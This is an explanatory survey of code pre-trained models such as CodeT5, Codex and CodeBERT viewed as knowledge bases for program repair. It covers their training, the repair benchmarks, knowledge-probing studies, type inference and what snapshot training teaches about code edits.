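# Code pre-trained models such as CodeT5 and Codex as knowledge bases: what they learn about code edits and how far it transfers

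## CodeT5, Codex and automatic program repair

Code pre-trained models are neural networks that learn from very large collections of source code, mostly from public GitHub repositories. Training hides part of a program, has the network predict it, and adjusts the network towards the right answer, repeating this many millions of times. This training does not label one program as faulty and another as its repair. Even so, researchers found in 2021 and 2022 that such models could write working functions and fix broken ones, and some began to treat them as stores of programming knowledge that could be drawn on with the right query. Much of that early work used CodeT5, from the software company Salesforce, and Codex, from the AI company OpenAI, both now far behind the best systems.

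### Tokens, training and prompts

A language model works on tokens, short strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A vocabulary of whole words suits source code poorly because programmers keep inventing new names. *Deep Learning for Code Intelligence* (Wan, He et al., 2024) describes a common remedy, byte pair encoding, which adds frequent fragments to the vocabulary and builds rare words from them. For example, it splits the variable name `number` into `num` and `ber`.

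Pre-training is the first, general stage of training, on a large body of code and text. It sets the model's parameters, the numerical weights whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of one task. For repair, those examples are pairs of faulty and fixed code, which researchers mine from the history of open-source projects. A prompt is the text a user gives to a finished model, and it does not change the parameters. A few-shot prompt includes a few worked examples, and a zero-shot prompt includes none.

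Xia, Wei and Zhang (2022) used a simple few-shot prompt for repair in *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models*. It began with a one-line comment asking for a fix to the buggy function, followed by a broken Fibonacci function and its repaired version, a second such pair from the same project as the target bug, and the target function under the same kind of heading. The model then continued the text. Without the examples, a model with no repair training has little indication that a patched function should come next. The pair from the same project also gave it a sample of the local coding style.

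### Next token or missing span

Models differ in which part of a program the training procedure hides. Take a short Python function that computes an average and guards against an empty list, with the guard's condition left blank:

```python
def average(values):
    total = sum(values)
    if ________:
        return 0
    return total / len(values)
```

A next-token model (also called a generative model) predicts each token from the tokens before it. At the blank, its input is only two lines and the word `if`. The name `average` is a hint, but the division that makes the guard necessary comes later, so the model can't use it, and `total > 100` would be valid Python at this point.

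An infilling model uses the code on both sides of the gap. Its input includes `return 0` and the division by `len(values)`, which together make it almost certain that the missing condition is an empty-list check. Masked-span prediction trains such a model by replacing random spans of several tokens in a program with placeholders and having the model output the missing spans.

The network's design usually goes with the training method. All these models are Transformers. A full Transformer has an encoder, which turns the whole input into an internal representation, and a decoder, which emits output one token at a time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 general text model, has only a decoder and was trained to predict the next token. T5, a text model from Google, has both halves and was trained to fill in masked spans.

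### CodeT5

CodeT5 applies T5's design to code. In *CodeT5*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that most earlier code models either used only the Transformer's encoder or only its decoder, or processed code as if it were English. Their model has 220 million parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, it was trained on 8.35 million functions in eight programming languages, drawn from CodeSearchNet, a research collection of GitHub functions, and from a set of C and C# code on Google's BigQuery service.

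Besides masked spans, the training included tasks specific to code. One involved identifiers, the names that programmers choose, such as `average`, `values` and `total` in the function above, unlike `if` and `return`, which belong to the language itself. The model had to label which tokens were identifiers and recover masked ones. Since a good name states what a value is for, Wang and colleagues expected this to push the model to learn the meaning of the code rather than its surface form. The model was also trained to generate functions from the comments developers write beside them, and comments from functions.

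Wang and colleagues reported that CodeT5 beat earlier models at detecting defects and duplicated code, and at generating text from code, code from text and code from code. They fine-tuned it for these tasks, as nearly everyone did with models of this size. Researchers later ran it on bugs without fine-tuning, a use it was not designed for.

### Codex

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) instead started with GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters, already trained on general text, and trained them further on Python. In May 2020 they collected 179 GB of unique Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. They removed files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, which left 159 GB, and trained for 100 billion tokens. Because GPT-3's vocabulary encoded indentation inefficiently, they added tokens for runs of spaces,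 which let them represent the code with about 30% fewer tokens. The paper calls this stage fine-tuning, although it amounts to more pre-training because it serves no single task.

Chen and colleagues expected Codex to benefit from starting with a model trained on English, since requests to it arrive in English. Training converged faster, but they observed no other difference, perhaps because the code collection was so large. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the developers of Code Llama, a later model family from Meta, found that a general model with further training on code beat the same architecture trained on code alone, for a given budget. The two findings may be compatible, since faster convergence helps when the budget is fixed.

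Codex's developers wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems, to measure what the model could do. Each problem has a function's first line, an English description and an average of 7.7 tests. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. Codex-S, which was further fine-tuned on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7%.

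Those figures rise steeply with repeated attempts. Given 100 tries per problem, Codex produced at least one working answer for 70.2%. The measure here is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes the tests. Chen and colleagues estimated it by generating n = 200 answers to a problem, counting the c that passed, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn from the 200 all fail. If 20 of the 200 are right, pass@1 is 10%, but pass@10 is already about 66%. Repair tools exploit exactly this, because they have tests to pick out the winner.

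Less is known about the versions of Codex that came after the paper. A distinct production version powered GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, and OpenAI sold access to further descendants through its API, which let users send requests to models on the company's machines. Sources disagree on how large these were. Xia and colleagues list the Codex they used at 12 billion parameters, while other papers put the later API versions at 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) lists the training data of the API model code-davinci-001 as unknown, so nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it included test files. The API later accepted the text after a gap as well as the text before it, which let Codex do infilling. Xia and colleagues could not inspect how it did this. Comparisons of "Codex" results across papers are therefore a little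 unreliable.

OpenAI now uses the name Codex for an agent program that runs a current model in a loop, with tools for editing files and executing commands. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from the research institute Epoch AI, lists it as an agent alongside Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code. The repair studies of 2022 and 2023 all concern the older Codex model and its API descendants.

### How automatic program repair works

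Automatic program repair uses software to generate fixes for bugs. For years the best tools relied on fix templates, which are patterns with blanks to fill in that experts wrote by hand for particular kinds of bug. Later tools treated repair as translation and learned it from pairs of buggy and fixed code. Xia and colleagues observe that both approaches are limited by the kinds of fix in their templates or training data. Code pre-trained models were appealing because they needed neither templates nor pairs.

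The tools discussed here follow a generate-and-validate procedure, which starts by locating the fault, usually with a separate tool that ranks lines by how suspicious they are. Many experiments on language models skip this step and supply the true location, which makes the task much easier. Xia and colleagues tested three set-ups, only one of which withheld the location. In that one, the model received a whole buggy function and wrote a new one. In another, they deleted the faulty chunk and had an infilling model replace it using the code on both sides. The third was limited to bugs with a one-line fix, so that next-token and infilling models could be compared directly.

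Next the tool generates candidate patches, often many, and may rank them before testing. A common method ranks them by the probability the model assigns to their tokens, with the most likely first. This works better than choosing at random. On HumanEval, a single Codex-S answer passed 37.7% of the time, and choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability out of 100 raised that to 44.5%.

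Then the tool runs the project's tests on each candidate. A patch is plausible if it passes all of them, and correct if it also does what the developer's fix does. Someone usually has to read both to judge whether the patch is correct.

Suppose a bug has turned the averaging function's guard into `len(values) == 1`, so that an empty list causes a division by zero. The project has two tests, which check that an empty list gives 0 and that the list 2, 4 gives 3. The patch `total <= 0` is plausible because it passes both, but it is wrong because it returns 0 for the list −3, −1, where the answer is −2. The patch `total == 0` is right for every list of whole numbers, because numbers that add up to zero also average zero. But it looks no more like the developer's `len(values) == 0` than the wrong patch does, so a comparison of the text alone would reject it. Chen and colleagues found the same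 problem with BLEU, a standard score for textual overlap, on which wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

### The benchmarks

Six collections of bugs supply most of the evidence on repair with these models.

| Benchmark | Language | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | Java | Real bugs from open-source projects, with the developers' fixes and tests that expose each fault |
| QuixBugs | Java and Python | 40 small classic algorithms, each with a fault in one line |
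| HumanEval-Java | Java | HumanEval problems rewritten in Java, with bugs added on purpose |
| BugsInPy | Python | Real bugs from open-source projects, a Python counterpart to Defects4J |
| TypeBugs | Python | Real type errors only: faults in which an operation receives a kind of value it cannot handle |
| ManySStuBs4J | Java | Single-statement fixes from the history of open-source projects, many of them sorted by pattern |

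The repair benchmarks suit different questions. The first studies of repair with Codex used only QuixBugs, whose 40 textbook programs look little like the code that developers maintain. Partly in response, Xia and colleagues used five datasets in three languages. ManySStuBs4J is far larger than the others but lacks tests for each bug, so it can be used to study which edit a model predicts, but not whether a patch works. HumanEval-Java was created because the older sets had been public for years, so models could have trained on the fixes.

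### Coding models in late 2026

Evaluation has since moved from single functions to whole repositories. The best-known repository-level test was SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from resolved issue reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood at the time, and must change the code without seeing the tests used to check its work. Some of those tests fail before a proper fix and pass after it. The rest should pass throughout, which checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems vetted by software engineers, was the standard measure of progress for a year and a half.

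OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, when the top score was 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. The audit found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one problem about type hints, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue report never mentions, so sound solutions that used another name failed. Tests can therefore reject good patches as well as accept bad ones. The audit covered only problems that had given a model trouble, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the full set, but it still means that about 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's other reason for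 stopping was contamination, as every frontier model it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, offers a harder test in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote its tasks from their own repositories, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would accept into the project. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) uses larger changes and stricter criteria. The score is a weighted sum over a list of criteria, and a solution that fails any blocking criterion gets zero, so the score is not simply the share of bugs fixed. A typical criterion is that an agent asked to fix a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in sibling code.

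On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Grok 4.7 was well behind at 28.6%, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 17.7%. Thirteen days later, Anthropic announced an upgraded model, Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and reported improvements in coding. FrontierCode tasks are much harder than filling in one line of a sorting routine, so these scores don't show that models still struggle with QuixBugs. Cognition also found that in 80% of the tasks, careful review led to a reference answer different from the fix the project had adopted. This should concern anyone who defines a correct patch as the developer's own.

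These systems also differ from CodeT5 in how much training follows pre-training. Developers now train their main models further before release, first to follow instructions and then, by reinforcement learning, to succeed at tasks such as coding. Code Llama was an early public example, with a foundation model and a separate Instruct version. In 2022, "without fine-tuning" meant that a model's skill at repair had to come from pre-training and the prompt. For a 2026 model, the phrase means only that the user has added no training, and the developer may already have trained the model on many bug fixes. A zero-shot repair by such a model is therefore good evidence of what it can do but weak evidence of what pre-training taught it. To measure what pre-training contributed, a researcher needs the weights from before the further training, which developers do not release for the strongest models.

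## What it means to call a code model a knowledge base

The phrase comes from research on natural language. A knowledge base is a database of facts, usually written as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). In 2019 a group at Facebook's AI laboratory and University College London asked whether a text model could serve as one, since its training data included much of the text from which people build such databases. Software engineering researchers took up the idea in 2022, first to work out the names of Java types and soon afterwards to repair code. *Domain Knowledge Matters* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2023), for instance, refers to the "huge knowledge base" inside Codex.

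### The fill-in-the-blank test

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel et al., 2019) introduced a test called LAMA, which turns each triple into a sentence with its object missing, such as "Dante was born in ____", and has a model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. By the paper's definition, a model knows a fact if it predicts the missing object. The test leaves the models' weights unchanged, so any correct predictions have to come from pre-training.

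The best model tested in "Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" was BERT-large, a text model from Google with 340 million parameters, trained to fill in masked words in Wikipedia and books. On 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. A conventional program for extracting triples from text scored 33.8%, but it was given the sentences that state the facts and help in matching names. BERT-large did best (74.5%) on relations where each subject has one object and each object one subject, such as countries and capitals. It scored 24.3% on relations with many valid objects and 1.4% on dates of birth.

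Petroni and colleagues regarded such scores as a lower bound on the model's knowledge. They had written one template for each relation, and other wordings sometimes did better, so a wrong answer might reflect only a poorly worded query. An ordinary knowledge base has the same weakness, since a query for `is-working-for` returns nothing if the relation is stored as `works-For`. Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might answer correctly because it had learned which words tend to occur together, without representing the fact.

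### Knowledge or guesswork

The lower-bound argument works only if correct answers reflect stored facts, because lucky guesses raise the score. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed how much guessing could contribute to a LAMA score. On average, the five most common objects for a relation cover 48% of its facts, and always answering with the most common object would score 22%. They therefore built a second test, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations but spreads the answers evenly, so that the top five cover under 8%. BERT-large's score fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Its outputs hardly changed, though, and its five most frequent predictions for a relation still covered 52% of the questions.

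Cao and colleagues then hid the subject too, leaving only "____ was born in ____". For more than half of the relations, the model's answers without the subject correlated above 0.6 with its answers when the subject was included. They call this "guided guessing", in which the prompt sets a distribution of likely answers and the subject shifts it moderately. This explains why, on questions about where people worked, the template "x used to work in y" scored 11% while "x was born in y" scored 40%. The guesses prompted by the second template happen to match LAMA's answers.

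Still, guessing from the prompt doesn't explain all of BERT-large's score. On WIKI-UNI, a model that gave one fixed answer per relation would score at most 1.7%, about a tenth of BERT-large's score. Some of the difference may come from clues in the subject's name. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* (2022) lists these clues among several objections to the knowledge-base view, along with answers that change when someone rewords or negates the question.

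The most direct reply came from Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, who measured the guess and subtracted it. They ran each prompt twice, once with the subject and once with a meaningless token in its place, and took the model's final internal vector at the blank each time. If V(x) is the vector with subject x and V(·) the vector without one, they predicted the answer from

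V(x) − V(·).

The uncorrected BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90% when the prompt named no one in particular, and it also answered "Christian" for Albanians. After the subtraction, its answer for Albanians was "Muslim". BERT-large's score on LAMA fell from 38.7% to 32.2%, as expected if guessing had inflated the old scores. On the balanced WIKI-UNI, its score rose from 22.6% to 26.1%, and the larger Llama 2's rose from 27.5% to 31.9%. These scores are higher than Cao and colleagues' partly because the model chose only among answers of the right type. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models could still serve as knowledge bases.

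In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024) instead removed the wording from their prompts. To get Einstein's year of birth, they give the model a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", but with many more pairs. Across four open models, the share of facts recovered rose from 0.45 with hand-written prompts to 0.61. Much of that gain came from showing the model the answer format, since the rise was only from 0.71 to 0.78 on a multiple-choice version with 100 options. Even so, the result supports Petroni and colleagues' view that a poor prompt can hide much of what a model knows.

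Cao and colleagues were right that the early scores overstated what BERT had stored, but their stronger conclusion looks too pessimistic, since roughly a quarter to a third of the facts remain after the correction. Their control, which hides what the question is about and checks whether the answer changes, is worth keeping for any test on code.

### The same test on code

*Pop Quiz! Do Pre-trained Code Models Possess Knowledge of Correct API Names?* (Zhuo, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced a counterpart of LAMA for Python. An API here is the set of functions and types that a library offers to other programs. Its full names run from the library down to the function, as in `numpy.linalg.multi_dot`. Each quiz hides one token of a full name, so a model has to recover `lin` from `numpy.____alg.multi_dot`. The paper's roughly 597,000 quizzes come from the repositories behind CodeSearchNet.

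CodeBERT, an encoder-only infilling model with 125 million parameters, got 23.9% of the function-call quizzes right on its first guess and had the right token among its top 50 guesses 68% of the time. A version with extra training on Python got 29.4% right on its first guess. CodeBERT's mistakes look like informed guesses. When `service` was blanked out of the Windows function `win32service.QueryServiceStatusEx`, it gave `api` a probability of 0.59 and `service` only 0.04. `win32api` is a real and common module, but the function's name contains the missing word.

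Zhuo and colleagues also compared libraries that were in the pre-training data with libraries that were not. On function calls, CodeBERT scored 24.0% for seen libraries and 21.5% for unseen ones. The drop was larger on import statements, from 26.5% to 20.5%. They read this as impressive generalisation, though nearly 98% of the distinct answer tokens in the unseen libraries also appeared in the seen ones. Programmers use names like `utils` and `file` in many libraries, so a model that has learned these habits can complete names from a library it has never trained on without having stored knowledge of that library.

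### How a model differs from a database

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* describes a language model as attractive because nobody has to design a schema (the fixed list of relations a database will hold) or label data by hand, and users can ask about any relation. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) describes what users give up in exchange, with examples from GPT-3.

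A database has explicit entries, so a user can list them, count them and find that one is missing. Wikidata even records that Alan Turing had no spouse. Given "Alan Turing married", GPT-3 continued with "Sara Lavington" with 21% probability. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) notes that a language model always guesses an answer, even about things it never learned. Getting a complete list from a model is just as hard. At the time, Wikidata held all 73 winners of the Turing Award, but recovering them from the model would have meant going far down a ranking that mixed true names with false ones.

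Database queries are also exact. The same query returns the same entry, and rewording is not an issue because the query language allows only certain forms. A model accepts any wording, but the wording affects the answer.

Many databases record a source for each entry, but a model does not. GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing died in the town of" with "Warrington", though he died in Wilmslow. Razniewski and colleagues suspect that reports of a memorial plaque at Warrington Crescent in London, near his birthplace, caused the error, but they had no way to check and, for the same reason, no obvious way to fix it. A curator can correct a database by overwriting one row, but a model has no row for the fact, and changing its weights may disturb other answers.

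They conclude that models can't replace knowledge bases but could help maintain them by giving a second opinion on new entries. However, GPT-3 correctly named several of Turing's colleagues, a relation that the major knowledge bases lacked. Code has a similar trade-off. A compiler's index of a library's types is exact and complete for that library, but it doesn't specify whether an empty list should give 0 or an error.

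### Five separate claims

The claim that a model is a knowledge base can mean several things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Let k be a piece of programming knowledge, such as the rule that Python's `/` operator produces a float (a number with a fractional part, such as 2.5 or 2.0). For a given model, the claim has five parts.

1. Storage. The parameters hold k. That is, some method recovers k from the trained model and fails on the same network without the training that taught k. The method need not be a prompt: researchers also read types from a model's internal activations.
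2. Retrieval. Some prompt that does not itself state k leads the unchanged model to output an answer that agrees with k. The answer must depend on the program in question, so it should be right more often than the answer the model gives with that program hidden. It should also survive rewording.
3. Sufficiency. Given a faulty program whose repair depends on k, the unchanged model produces a correct patch, and not merely a plausible one.
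4. Transfer. Retrieval and repair work about as well on programs that were absent from the training data, in both their faulty and fixed versions, as on programs that were present.
5. Correction. Someone can replace k with a new rule so that every output that depends on k changes to match, and no other output does.

According to *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024), AlKhamissi and colleagues drew up a different list of requirements in 2022: access to knowledge, editing, consistency across equivalent wordings, reasoning over stored knowledge, and explainability. Access and consistency together correspond to retrieval here, and editing corresponds to correction. Their list doesn't include sufficiency for a patch, which matters less for facts like birthplaces than for code repair, where a tool has to turn its knowledge into a working change.

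A small function shows how the five come apart. It prints a line for each box needed to pack some items:

```python
def pack(items, per_box):
    count = items / per_box
    for i in range(count):
        print("box", i + 1)
```

The division makes `count` a float, and `range` accepts only integers, so Python stops with a type error even when 8 items fill two boxes of 4 exactly.

Suppose a user asks a model for the type of `count`, a Python variable that holds the result of a division, and the model predicts `int`, the type for whole numbers. Most variables called `count` do hold whole numbers, but this one is a `float`. When the user renames the variable to `q`, the model predicts `float`. The rule about division was stored in the parameters, but the model failed to retrieve it with the original prompt because the variable's name outweighed it. The reverse error is harder to notice. A model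 that predicts `int` for every variable called `count`, whatever the code does, would score well on a test made of ordinary programs, and its creators might credit it with knowledge of types that it does not have.

Next, suppose the model answers `float` under both names, and also answers correctly that `range` needs whole numbers. When asked for a repair, it writes `range(int(count))`. This removes the error and passes a test with 8 items, but with 10 items `int` cuts 2.5 down to 2, leaving two items without a box. The right repair rounds up with `math.ceil(count)`. The model's knowledge of types was correct and retrievable, but a correct repair also required knowing what the boxes were for.

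Real models also fail to use facts they have. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately obtained each model's own figures. The models often gave answers that contradicted those figures. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a simple formula using only surface cues predicted their choices better than their own figures did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their figures more when the figures were more reliable, and prompting for step-by-step reasoning made models of every size use their figures more. The gap between having a fact and using it therefore seems to narrow with scale and better prompting, but the study tested comparisons of quantities such as river lengths, and code repair requires more than such comparisons.

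Transfer can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. If the training data contained `pack` together with its repair, the model could reproduce `math.ceil` there and still write `int` in a function that calculates how many buses a school trip needs. Testing the model on `pack` alone would not show whether it had memorized one fix or understood rounding in general.

Correction is separate from the other four conditions, as a change in Python shows. In Python 2, dividing one whole number by another with `/` gave a whole number, so `int` was the right answer for `count` and the loop ran (one box short for 10 items). Python 3 changed the rule so that `/` gives a float. A model with Python 2's rule could have met the other four conditions in full for Python 2 programs. Updating it would mean changing its behaviour on every such division while leaving alone the `//` operator, which still rounds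 down. In a database, this is an edit to one entry. How well such updates work in code models is part of the question of missing and outdated knowledge.

### A "neural knowledge base" of Java type names

*Prompt-tuned Code Language Model as a Neural Knowledge Base for Type Inference* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest early use of the phrase "knowledge base" for code, and it cites the work of Petroni and colleagues as its starting point. It addresses a common problem with Java code copied from Stack Overflow, where a snippet may use a type called `URL` without the import line that identifies it. The type could be `java.net.URL`, from Java's standard library, or `com.google.gwt.http.client.URL`, from a Google toolkit for web pages, and the code won't compile until someone supplies the full name.

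Earlier tools found the full name behind a short name in code by looking it up in an actual database, a dictionary indexed by short names and their surrounding code. Building one requires compiling many projects that use each library, and the lookup fails for any name or context that isn't in it. Huang and colleagues replaced the dictionary with CodeBERT and treated the missing part of the name as a blank for the model to fill in.

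They first fine-tuned CodeBERT, using a method they call prompt tuning. They took source files from the libraries themselves, which are easier to compile than all the projects that use them, and wrote in the full name of every type. Each statement containing such a name became a training example, along with up to two statements on either side. They then masked the whole part of the name that had been missing, including its dots, and trained the model to restore it. The number of tokens in the answer is unknown at test time, so they tried every blank length from 3 to 69 tokens and kept the prediction with the highest average probability.

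The data consisted of 39,255 files from Android, the Google toolkit, Java's standard library, and the libraries Hibernate, Joda Time and XStream. Huang and colleagues set aside 60% of the files for testing and tuned the model on up to 40%. Accuracy is the share of names that the model restored exactly, averaged over the six sources.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT, untouched | 0.31 |
| Tuned on 10% of the files | 0.85 |
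| Tuned on 30% | 0.89 |
| Tuned on 40% | 0.89 |
| Tuned on 40%, masking random tokens instead of the whole gap | 0.36 |

In this experiment the other type names in each example were already complete, which makes the task easier. The test on real snippets was harder because every type name was incomplete. On 268 snippets from Stack Overflow, the model tuned on 30% of the files averaged 0.91, against 0.87 and 0.71 for the two best dictionary tools, SnR and COSTER. It also scored 0.89 on 120 snippets of no more than three lines, where a dictionary has very little context to match. On Hibernate, however, it scored 0.76, well behind both older tools.

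Huang and colleagues think the jump from 0.31 to 0.85 shows that pre-training had already stored the names, and they describe tuning as stimulating the model to recognise patterns from its pre-training. They have some evidence for this. About 71% of the names in the test files never appeared in the 10% used for tuning. On the Stack Overflow snippets, accuracy was 0.98 for names that tuning had covered. It was still 0.75 for new names in familiar contexts and 0.67 for new names in new contexts, whereas a dictionary would score zero on names it lacked.

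Other results suggest that tuning itself taught the model a good deal. No tuning example used the package `com.cloudbees.api.config`, and the model got its types wrong all 17 times. Most new names came from packages whose other types appeared in the tuning examples, so the model could often combine a familiar prefix with the short name in the snippet. The study did not test a network of the same design that was tuned without pre-training, so the contributions of pre-training and tuning cannot be separated. For the model before tuning, the study establishes only the figure of 0.31, which may be a lower bound because a different prompt can change the result considerably.

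The study gives little evidence about whether the model's knowledge transfers to names it has never seen, because "unseen" here means only absent from the tuning files. CodeBERT's pre-training data may have contained the same names, and Huang and colleagues did not check. The study also does not test whether that knowledge is enough to complete a coding task, since they did not aim to make the snippets compile or to repair faulty ones.

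The errors show how this knowledge base differs from a dictionary. The model sometimes produced names that do not exist, such as one with `harm..security` instead of `harmony.security`, which a dictionary lookup would not return. It also tended to answer `java.util.Date` where the snippet needed `java.sql.Date`, unless something nearby mentioned SQL, which is again guessing guided by the surrounding code. About a quarter of its errors on the snippets came from the renaming of the package `javax.persistence` to `jakarta.persistence`, because the tuning files used the new name and the older snippets expected the old one. Huang and colleagues reasonably count these as false alarms, but a dictionary could hold both names with their version numbers, while the tuned model had no record of versions to consult.

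### The argument for the knowledge-base view

People who call CodeT5 or Codex a knowledge base for repair usually mean that a developer can use the knowledge in its parameters without further training. That claim can fail in three separate ways, each of which leaves a weaker version. If the knowledge can't be corrected, the model is a reference work that nobody can revise, which may be good enough for a stable language. If the knowledge doesn't transfer to new bugs, the model is a store of known fixes, and a search engine might do as well. If the knowledge isn't enough to produce a patch, the model can still suggest a type or a function name to a person who then writes the patch.

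1. Pre-training on public code leaves knowledge in a model's parameters that bears on faults, including which functions libraries offer, what types values have and how programmers usually change code.
2. A prompt can draw this knowledge out of the unchanged model, and the answers depend on the program at hand, beyond what its names and the prompt's wording would suggest.
3. For a useful share of real bugs, what the prompt draws out is enough to produce a correct patch.
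4. This remains true for code whose faulty and fixed versions were both absent from the training data.
5. When some of the knowledge is wrong or out of date, developers can correct it without damaging the rest.

Therefore, a code pre-trained model can serve as a knowledge base for program repair without further training.

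## What pre-training teaches about code edits

CodeT5 was pre-trained on single functions and Codex on whole Python files, each as it stood when it was collected. These data give little reason to expect that the models learned how programmers usually change code, yet using them as knowledge bases for repair relies on that knowledge. A model can learn a lot from such data about what correct code tends to look like and still know little about how faulty code becomes correct code.

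### Snapshots and changes

A code edit changes a program from one version to another. Programmers record edits as commits in Git, a version-control system. Each commit saves the project after a change, along with a short message describing the change, so comparing a commit with the one before it shows the edit.

For years, most training collections left out edit history. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) calls them snapshot corpora because they hold one version of each repository, usually the latest. Such a corpus contains either the faulty code or its fix, but not both, depending on whether the bug had been fixed by the day of collection.

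Some faulty and fixed versions do end up in the same corpus. Chopra cites a finding that 17% of the files in The Stack v2, a large public code collection, have a newer version in their repository, sometimes with a bug fixed. The corpus may also contain that newer version, taken from another copy of the project, but the two would be separate documents with nothing to mark one as the correction of the other. Codex had also trained on general text, which probably included tutorials and forum answers that print broken code beside its repair, so its training data may have included some real edits by accident.

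The training tasks add to the problem. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *CCT5* that these tasks usually present one piece of code, perhaps with its comment, and teach the model to capture that code's syntax and meaning. But an edit involves two pieces of code, and the difference between them is what matters.

### How infilling can still produce an edit

Here is a function with a one-character bug:

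```python
def shipping_cost(weight):
    cost = 4.50 + 1.25 * weight
    if weight > 20:  # surcharge for heavy parcels
        cost = cost - 3.00
    return cost
```

The line inside the `if` should add 3.00 instead of subtracting it. A repair tool can delete the line and have an infilling model fill the gap. The comment mentions a surcharge, so the model will probably generate an addition, perhaps `cost = cost + 5.00`. Inserting this line changes the minus to a plus, so the tool has edited the program even though the model only filled in missing code.

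The amount is now wrong because the figure 3.00 appeared only in the line that the tool deleted. That line had one wrong character, as faulty lines often do. Infilling also ranks candidates by how well they fit the surrounding code, regardless of how much they differ from the old line.

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Let *old* be the faulty line, *new* a candidate replacement and *context* the rest of the function. Then

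p(new | old, context) ∝ p(new | context) × p(old | new, context),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". An infilling model estimates the first factor. The second is the chance that a programmer who meant to write the new line would have written the old one by mistake, and a model can learn it only from mistakes shown with their corrections. Suppose the infilling model gives `cost + 5.00` a probability of 4% and `cost + 3.00` only 1%. If one programmer in a thousand who means `+ 3.00` types `- 3.00`, and one in a million who means `+ 5.00` does, the correct line comes out 250 times as likely as the other.

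The surrounding code is enough to fix many real bugs, and infilling repaired a fair number of them in the 2022 and 2023 studies. A model that rewrites the whole function has the faulty line in its input, but training on snapshots doesn't specifically teach it to treat that line as a mistake, so it may copy it.

### Fifteen models under the same conditions

Even if no pre-training task shows a model real edits, some tasks might prepare it for repair better than others. Published scores can't show whether they do, because the models also differ in size and training data. Niu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Pretrained Models of Source Code by Re-pretraining*, therefore pre-trained 14 of 15 code models again. They trained each on the same 6.4 million functions from CodeSearchNet for 500,000 steps, with the same network dimensions. For the remaining model, CodeT5, they seem to have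 used the released version.

They then fine-tuned every model on pairs of buggy and fixed Java functions. The score is exact match, the share of test functions for which the model's output is identical to the developer's fix, so correct patches that differ from it don't count. Short functions have under 50 tokens and medium ones 50 to 100. The results for seven of the models follow.

| Model | Network | Pre-training task | Short | Medium |
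|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | Encoder and decoder | Masked spans, identifier tasks, comments from code and code from comments | 20.36% | 9.83% |
| CoTexT | Encoder and decoder | Masked spans, with code and comment joined | 20.15% | 9.33% |
| DeepDebug | Encoder and decoder | Masked spans, code only | 18.06% | 9.80% |
| CodeGPT-adapted | Decoder only | Next token | 17.82% | 7.50% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Encoder only | Masked tokens, and where each variable's value comes from | 16.70% | 7.92% |
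| T5-learning | Encoder and decoder | Masked spans, with code and comments separate | 16.58% | 7.30% |
| C-BERT | Encoder only | Masked tokens | 15.44% | 4.98% |

Niu and colleagues conclude that bug fixing benefits from fine-grained tasks, in which the model restores scattered tokens. They think it also benefits from tasks that classify individual tokens, such as labelling identifiers, because repair involves finding the fault and rewriting it, and finding it resembles classification. GraphCodeBERT's lead over C-BERT fits this. The evidence for fine-grained tasks is weaker and rests partly on a comparison of PLBART, which reconstructs damaged code, with ProphetNet-Code, which predicts several upcoming tokens at once. PLBART did better on medium functions, but ProphetNet-Code had more exact matches on short ones (17.92% against 17.35%).

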